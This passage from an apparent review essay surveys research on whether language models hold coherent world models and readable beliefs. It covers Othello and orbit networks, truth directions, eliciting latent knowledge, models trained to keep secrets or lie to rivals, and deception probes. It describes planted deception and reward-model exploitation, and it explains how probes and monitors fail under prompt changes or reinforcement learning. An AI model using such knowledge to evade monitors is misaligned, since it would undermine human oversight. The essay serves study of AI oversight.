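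In both studies, the network trained on random data was more coherent. This makes sense, because random play and random driving reach states that experts avoid. But the random datasets were also much larger, with over 30 times as many routes as the shortest-route set and over 100 times as many games as the championship set, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from randomness.

The third application tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. A "state" here is the set of seatings that the clues so far leave open. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full seating, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seatings open, it often gave different answers about whether a further statement was possible. The highest compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, and no model's recall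 exceeded 0.57.

Despite these low scores, GPT-4 may have had a fairly good but unreliable model of the seating, rather than none. The researchers tried five further statements for each pair of clue sets and counted a single disagreement as failure. A language model that judged each statement wrongly 16 percent of the time, at random, would also score about 0.21.

### Orbits without gravity

A coherent world model should also be useful for tasks it wasn't trained for. Kepler's laws could predict where a planet would be, but Newton's laws also explained tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned something like Newton's laws.

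Their method, called an inductive bias probe, tests how a trained network extrapolates rather than reading its activations. The researchers train the network further on many small datasets, each assigning answers that depend only on the state of the world, and then test it on new inputs. If the network relies on the state, it should give the same answer to any two inputs that share a state, and usually different answers to inputs that don't.

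The orbit network had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. But when the researchers retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points in our own solar system, its other predictions were poor. They then repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and searched for a formula that fitted the network's answers. Newton's law is

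$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. Four other samples produced four other formulas, all equally meaningless. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the data were good enough.

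The results for Othello are more mixed. When the new task used arbitrary yes-or-no labels for boards, a transformer that had already learned Othello scored about the same as an untrained one for giving the same board the same answer (0.70 against 0.71), and worse for separating different boards (0.62 against 0.84). But when the new task was a natural question about the board, which colour had more discs, prior training raised accuracy from 75 to 96 percent.

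This may be because a network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar answers for boards that differ by a disc or two. The test used boards reached by reordering the same few moves, so many were probably similar. Arbitrary labels may therefore be a poor test of whether the network represents the board.

Vafa and colleagues propose instead that the networks keep only enough of the board to work out the legal moves. When they retrained one to draw the board, it often got squares wrong but still drew a board with exactly the right legal moves. The trained networks were also more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. This explanation is more worrying for alignment because it suggests that a network may drop whatever its training task didn't need, even if people care about it.

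### Ellipses instead of forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the orbit network's failure to design choices. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn from data that token 3,500 was next to token 3,501, which it did only roughly. A linear probe on the network's token vectors recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, which is a bad basis for calculating distances, let alone forces.

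Liu and colleagues made three changes to a simpler version of the task, in which every planet circled the same star.

1. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points started out close together.
2. They added noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors in the network's predictions fed into later ones until planets fell into the sun or flew off.
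3. They varied how many past positions the network could see.

In the network given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. In the network given only two, they recovered the force with about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The network with the longer history seemed to fit an ellipse and follow it, as Kepler might have, and it also made more accurate long-range predictions.

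So the network with the long history had an accurate world model, but not the one researchers had been looking for. This is the ontology mismatch from the discussion of latent knowledge, in a case simple enough to identify. Someone who probed only for force would have concluded that the network understood orbits imperfectly.

The Newtonian result follows largely from restricting the network to two past positions. Over a short interval, the next position is roughly a fixed combination of the last two positions and the force, so a network that sees only those two has to compute something close to the force to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues chose two because they knew that Newton's equation requires it. They describe this as a minimal assumption, and for physics it may be, but nobody knows the equivalent restriction for a model of human deception, for example. The evidence also comes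 only from linear probes, which don't show whether the network uses the force or would apply it to a new task.

### Can a failed test show that a world model is absent?

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that behavioural tests alone usually can't show that a model lacks a world model. Interpretability studies of Othello networks suggest robust world models, while behavioural tests suggest weaker ones. The paper argues that before concluding that a model has no world model, researchers must either examine its internals or give a reason to think that their test drew out everything the model could do.

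In the taxi networks, for example, a probe could recover the taxi's location more than 90 percent of the time. The shortest-route network may therefore have represented the taxi's location after a detour but not been trained to use that information. More varied training might have fixed this without adding anything to the network's map.

How much this matters depends on the strategy. An alarm could still work if its probe stayed accurate after a detour, but editing the position would fail if the network didn't use it after the detour. Anyone who relies on a model being too incoherent to plan against its overseers needs to know that it lacks the ability. A failed test doesn't establish this, because a better prompt might bring the ability out.

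### Grids that models learn from a prompt

Language models can build new representations while reading a prompt, without any change to their weights. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues assigned an unrelated word to each square of a hidden grid, then gave models long lists of the words visited on a random walk across it. As the list grew, the activations for words on neighbouring squares moved closer together, until their arrangement resembled the grid.

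*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, could use such a grid. The models reliably continued a walk when the next word followed it immediately. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, which puts a few formatting tokens in between. Their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

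In a harder task, the prompt contained the walk and then examples of a simple rule, such as moving two squares down. The model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best score was about 40 percent, on a four-by-four grid. When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75 percent, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Activations for the same words also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk. The models seemed to have built a map during the walk but failed to carry it over to the examples.

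GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which can write out their reasoning first, did better when the hidden structure was a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when they received the coordinates, which again suggests that they could follow the rule but could not rely on a map they had to infer.

### Worked examples from other worlds

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that showing models solved problems before the real question improved accuracy in all nine models they tested. The prompts included up to 32 solved problems, each with its own random walk and a new assignment of words to squares, and none contained the answer. Accuracy rose even when the solved problems used a different shape of grid from the question.

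Probes found the grid in the activations equally well with and without worked examples in the prompt. But the examples changed the directions in which the grid was represented, so a probe trained on prompts with examples did badly on prompts without them. This matters for anyone who monitors activations, because a change in prompt style can make a probe fail even though the information is still there.

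Matsutani and colleagues tested whether three Qwen3 models used the grid by erasing it from the models' activations and comparing the damage with that from erasing random directions. The difference grew in all 15 combinations of model and grid when they added 16 worked examples, and the growth was statistically significant in 12 of them. They conclude that the examples increase the models' use of the grid.

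The detailed figures support this less clearly. With examples, erasing random directions did less damage in all 15 cases, but erasing the grid did more damage in only eight. Much of the change therefore came from the models becoming more robust to random interference. This is consistent with the models relying relatively more on the grid, but it isn't strong evidence that they used it much more than before.

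A model can also take a shortcut by learning never to repeat a word. On a four-by-four grid, the examples of the rule and the question together use 13 of the 16 words, which leaves only three to guess from. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys most of the information about the grid, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before. They accept that elimination explains much of the improvement, though accuracy among the three remaining words also rose above chance.

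Closed models gave better evidence. Matsutani and colleagues tested Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Terra without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-6.1-Terra still scored above 80 percent with 32 examples. Shuffling the walk clearly hurt all three models' performance, so they were relying on its order. However, the researchers couldn't examine these models' activations.

### A strategy game for frontier models

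Most of these tests use worlds small enough to write down completely. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations trade, form alliances and fight over hundreds of turns. The researchers can read every hidden variable, and they can save a game, change one thing and run it again to see what difference the change makes.

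Eleven language models answered three kinds of question about 475 games. They forecast quantities, such as population, and events, such as the capture of a city. They inferred hidden facts, such as which civilisation was most aggressive or how fast cities grew under that game's rules. They also predicted the effects of edits, such as a change to a treasury.

In the table, 0 is the score for a simple baseline, such as continuing the current trend, guessing, or predicting that an edit will have no effect. The ceilings estimate the best score someone could get if they knew the game's full state and rules but not its future random events.

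| | Forecasting quantities | Civilisations' traits | Hidden rules | Direction of an effect | Size of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.23 | −0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
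| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.39 |

GLM-5.3 forecast quantities best but identified the civilisations' traits no better than chance. Most models could predict the direction of an edit's effect, but all eleven would have predicted its size more accurately by assuming no effect. They overreacted, often expecting more than twice the real change. They also changed their forecasts about as much after a placebo edit that did almost nothing.

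These weaknesses matter for conditioning a predictor, because that strategy relies on the model to infer a hidden situation from a few observations and work out what follows. A good forecasting record wouldn't show that the model can do this.

The row for GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual supports the argument about failed tests. The manual described the game's rules and patterns from 447 other games. With the manual and some tools, the same model tripled its score on hidden rules and beat the no-effect baseline. So its original score was low partly because it didn't know this unusual game, which the researchers had modified, rather than because it couldn't reason about causes. Even with this help, its overall score was only about halfway to the ceiling.

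The scores correlated with the models' results in real-world forecasting contests at between 0.79 and 0.95, though each comparison covered only four to six models. To save money, Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a tenth of the questions and at medium reasoning effort. Stronger models have come out since.

Nearly perfect prediction of the next step is weak evidence of coherence in a model of any size, because the Connect-4 argument is mathematical. The scores of particular networks carry over much less well to other models. The taxi and orbit networks learned from a single kind of data, while frontier models learn from a huge variety, which seems to help. GPT-4's results on the seating puzzles are several model generations old. By September, prompting and newer models had partly overcome the hidden-grid failures of early 2026.

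The gap between forecasting well and inferring what is hidden has lasted longer, since it appears both in small Othello networks and in models from late 2026. But the Freeciv tests examine only outputs, so they can't show whether a frontier model has one coherent picture of the game that it sometimes fails to use, or several partial ones.

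## Do language models hold beliefs that can be read?

A strategy that involves asking an AI for the truth needs the AI to have beliefs about statements, such as "the diamond is in the vault". Representing a game or a map, as an Othello network represents where the discs are, is not enough. To believe a statement, a model has to mark it as true in some way and use that mark when it generates text.

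Language models also process many statements they have no reason to accept. A model that reads a flat-earther's blog may represent the claim that the Earth is flat, the author's confidence in it, and how a typical reader would react. A probe could pick up any of these.

### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that training a system only to predict text doesn't rule out its having beliefs. Critics who think it does, they say, confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people keep track of what is true. They propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

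The first is accuracy, meaning that the representation should be right about things the model can be expected to know. Researchers can test this only on settled facts, where "true" coincides with "believed by most Westerners" and "easy to verify online", so they have to leave out the contested questions that people would most like to ask. Even on settled facts, high accuracy can mislead. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined a probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on sentences without the word "not". When they tested it on negated sentences, its accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

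Coherence is easier to test because nobody needs to know the answers. No one knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Its probability for a sentence also shouldn't change when the sentence is reworded.

Uniformity means that the same way of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. It would let people read beliefs about things they can't check. A model might instead track truth differently for each subject, and then nobody would know where in the model to find those beliefs. Researchers can test uniformity by training a probe on one subject and trying it on another, but only if they know the answers for both.

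The last condition, use, is the hardest to test. If researchers edit a model's representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The expected result is much less clear when they reverse a belief, because an honest model and a deceptive model both do better with true beliefs but write opposite things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest using tasks with an obvious aim. For example, a model that no longer believes umbrellas keep people dry should stop recommending one for a walk in the rain.

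A model's representation of what an educated person would say could also meet all four conditions. It would be accurate on settled facts, fairly coherent and much the same across subjects, and using it would help the model predict text. This is the human simulator from the discussion of latent knowledge.

### Searching for consistency

The best-known early attempt to read beliefs used coherence and avoided labels altogether, since human labels contain human mistakes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called it contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two texts, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". A linear probe turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true, $p^+$ for "yes" and $p^-$ for "no". Training then makes the following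 loss as small as possible, on average over many questions:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but useless. If the probe gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

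On average, the method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with the right labels scored 83.7 percent. When the prompt for one model, UnifiedQA, included wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the method's accuracy stayed above 82 percent. The method seemed to have found correct information inside the model that the model's answers didn't reflect.

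Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has no particular connection with knowledge. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A probe could set

$$p^+ = h, \qquad p^- = 1 - h.$$

The probe's two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe is therefore perfect by the method's own standard, even though it detects the letter k. A second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that sorts the questions in any way, without changing a slightly corrected version of the loss.

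The theorems show only that such probes exist. They might not be linear, and training might not find them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly with film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many identified the added word every time. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

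In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and giving wrong answers about companies, but did not include her opinion of the text in question. Almost half the probes still gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

One problem is that the method depends on which features stand out. It first removes the most obvious difference between the two texts, which is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method then assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

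Farquhar and colleagues doubt Burns's suggestion that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so that people could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Those beliefs are consistent too, so adding more consistency conditions would not identify the model's own. This seems right, and it means contrast-consistent search can't separate what a model believes from what a human would believe. The Alice experiments are weaker evidence for the same point because, as Farquhar and colleagues accept, the probes may just have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer in the text.

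### Directions for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023) went back to using labels in *The Geometry of Truth*. They ran simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" through Llama-2 models and found that the activations for true and false statements separated along a line. In the larger models, probes trained on statements comparing numbers were more than 95 percent accurate at classifying statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false.

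A text predictor may keep track of truth because doing so helps it predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies a one-layer network trained on sequences of two facts, either both correct or both random. A correct first fact lets the network predict the second more confidently, and a direction for truth emerges in its activations. But "true" in this toy setting means only that a pair of words matches the pairing in reliable text, so the direction could equally well represent what is commonly believed.

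Marks and Tegmark also tested whether Llama-2 used the direction. They derived it from statements about cities, then shifted the model's activations along it for statements about Spanish translations. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated a false statement like a true one, the shift scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The reverse shift, from true to false, scored 0.97.

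That isn't strong evidence, because a direction that separated likely from unlikely text also worked, scoring 0.70 and 0.54 in the same test. It did so even though it was worse than chance at recognising truth in some other datasets, where likely text was often false. For example, the likeliest country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. For the Spanish words, true statements were nearly always the likely ones, so moving along either direction could have had much the same effect. Marks and Tegmark also say that they can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed", because they used only uncontroversial statements.

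Work since 2023 has found that the directions are less general than they first appeared. The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four small models. In the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on plain statements about cities scored close to 0 on the same kind of statement with "not" added, though its score recovered in the middle layers. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the original one. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored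 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' answers, so the models may not have known the answers to the hardest sums.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whose truth a probe measures. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one type of truth, such as logic, science or the events of a novel, worked well on the others. They failed in two situations, scoring about 0.55. In one, the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement was unexpected and counted as a lie.

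On the second test, a pure truth detector would score 0 and a pure detector of what the user expects would score 1. A score near the middle suggests that the probes measured neither cleanly. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence of a general truth direction. But to do well on the second test, that probe has to label true statements as lies. It may be good at detecting dishonesty, as the researchers define it, without detecting what the model believes.

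There is also little evidence that the model relies on the general direction. Steering along subject-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The representation that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition may therefore differ from the one that meets their use condition.

### Models with planted errors

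Researchers can test whether a probe follows the truth or the output by training a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Each answered correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and made a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In Bob's arithmetic, the first digit of every sum is one too high, so 37 + 15 = 62.

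The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best method closed 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between an untruthful and a truthful score. When they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it closed 75 percent of the gap, reaching an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the untruthful score and 0.87 for the truthful one.

This is encouraging because the models kept the right answer in a readable form even while writing the wrong one. Probes worked best on the middle layers. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead, repeating Bob's errors.

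The experiment is less informative about human beliefs. Researchers knew the answers even to the hard questions, so the experiment included no case where the model was right and people were wrong. The models had also learned their correct answers under Alice's name, and some prompts asked what Alice or Bob "thinks". A probe might have been reading what Alice would say, which is again the belief of a character.

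### Models that keep secrets

Testing a model on a secret avoids part of this problem, since outsiders have no opinion about the secret for the model to imitate. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. The secret word and the gender never appeared in the training data, so those models had to infer them. A smaller AI then tried to guess the secret using various tools.

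A black-box method did best in all three settings. White-box methods also helped consistently, but less. This matches the larger comparison of audits for hidden objectives, where a black-box tool also did best.

These results show that auditors can sometimes elicit a fact from a model without finding its internal representation. It still seems right that a model has to represent a fact in order to act on it, but looking inside the model isn't always necessary to get at the fact, as researchers often argue it is. It is uncertain how far this extends. The models learned to keep their secrets through fairly brief extra training, and a model that had concealed something throughout its training might be harder to catch from outside. The auditors were also small models, and may have made poor use of what the white-box tools showed them.

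The researchers could score every guess because they had planted the secrets. An auditor who got a confession from a real model would still have to work out whether it was true, and activations could provide a second source of evidence.

### Reporters inside and outside the model

Researchers can train a model to report on itself instead of building a probe. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of weights that stay off while the model works. Once it has answered, researchers switch them on, and an "honest persona" reviews the answer. The persona's training examples came from a stronger AI that knew which instructions had led the model to misbehave.

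They tested this on a Llama version of the model that Marks and colleagues had built for auditing, which exploits made-up flaws in the systems that score its answers. One such flaw is that the systems supposedly give higher scores to answers that state the population of every country mentioned. An outsider would see nothing dishonest in such an answer. The persona flagged 96.6 percent of the bad answers and passed 95.3 percent of the clean ones, for an overall accuracy of 96 percent. An ordinary Llama model reviewing the same answers was 72.2 percent accurate and missed more than half of the bad ones. The persona's written reviews sometimes named the made-up flaw.

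This method comes closest of those in this section to separating what a model knows from what a human would believe. But the ordinary Llama hadn't been trained as a reviewer in the same way, so that training may explain some of the difference. It is also unclear how directly the persona reads the original model's state. In the best version, the extra weights are active while the model rereads its answer, which changes the activations. When the researchers kept the original activations and switched the weights on only afterwards, accuracy fell to between 85 and 87 percent.

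Another option is a separate decoder that turns activations into words, such as LatentQA or Activation Oracles, which Dietz and colleagues mention. If people train a decoder on questions they can answer, it could become a human simulator, like the reporter in the vault. The activation descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in their audits need no human labels, which removes one reason for a decoder to imitate people. But a model also represents what people think, so a description that mentions a safe diamond may not show whether the model believes the diamond is safe or expects the user to believe it.

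### What deception probes measure

A deception monitor can work despite some of this uncertainty, as long as it flags outputs that the model represents as false. In early tests, probes achieved AUROC scores of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. Later results were much worse. In one test, the average AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, even though the training had not targeted the probe. This drop might suggest that the models had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

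Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that such a score can have a duller explanation. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the number and tell a rival the opposite. Suppose someone trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In every one of them, the true number is also the number the model is supposed to say, so the training data can't determine which of the two the probe has learned. With rivals the two are always opposites, and therefore

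$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1.$$

In a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time, the probe scored 0.006 for truth and 0.994 for the prescribed answer at the last layer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, so the true number could still be read from them. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may have raised its score.

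Validating a probe on honest behaviour doesn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave a Llama model 14 instructions and trained a new probe for each. With rivals, these new probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while a probe trained once and reused for all 14 instructions never scored below 0.875. The two approaches differed most on one instruction, where the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused one scored 0.986, even though both had been perfectly accurate with allies.

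Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains the earlier failures. The game is very simple, and because the prompt states the number, the better probe may only be reading a copy of it. In a version where models had to infer the number, none deceived reliably enough for a proper test. The study also didn't test whether the models used the information the probes found.

The remedy is to include examples of deception, labelled with the truth, in the probe's training data. This separates the truth from what the model is supposed to say, but not from what people believe, because people supply the labels.
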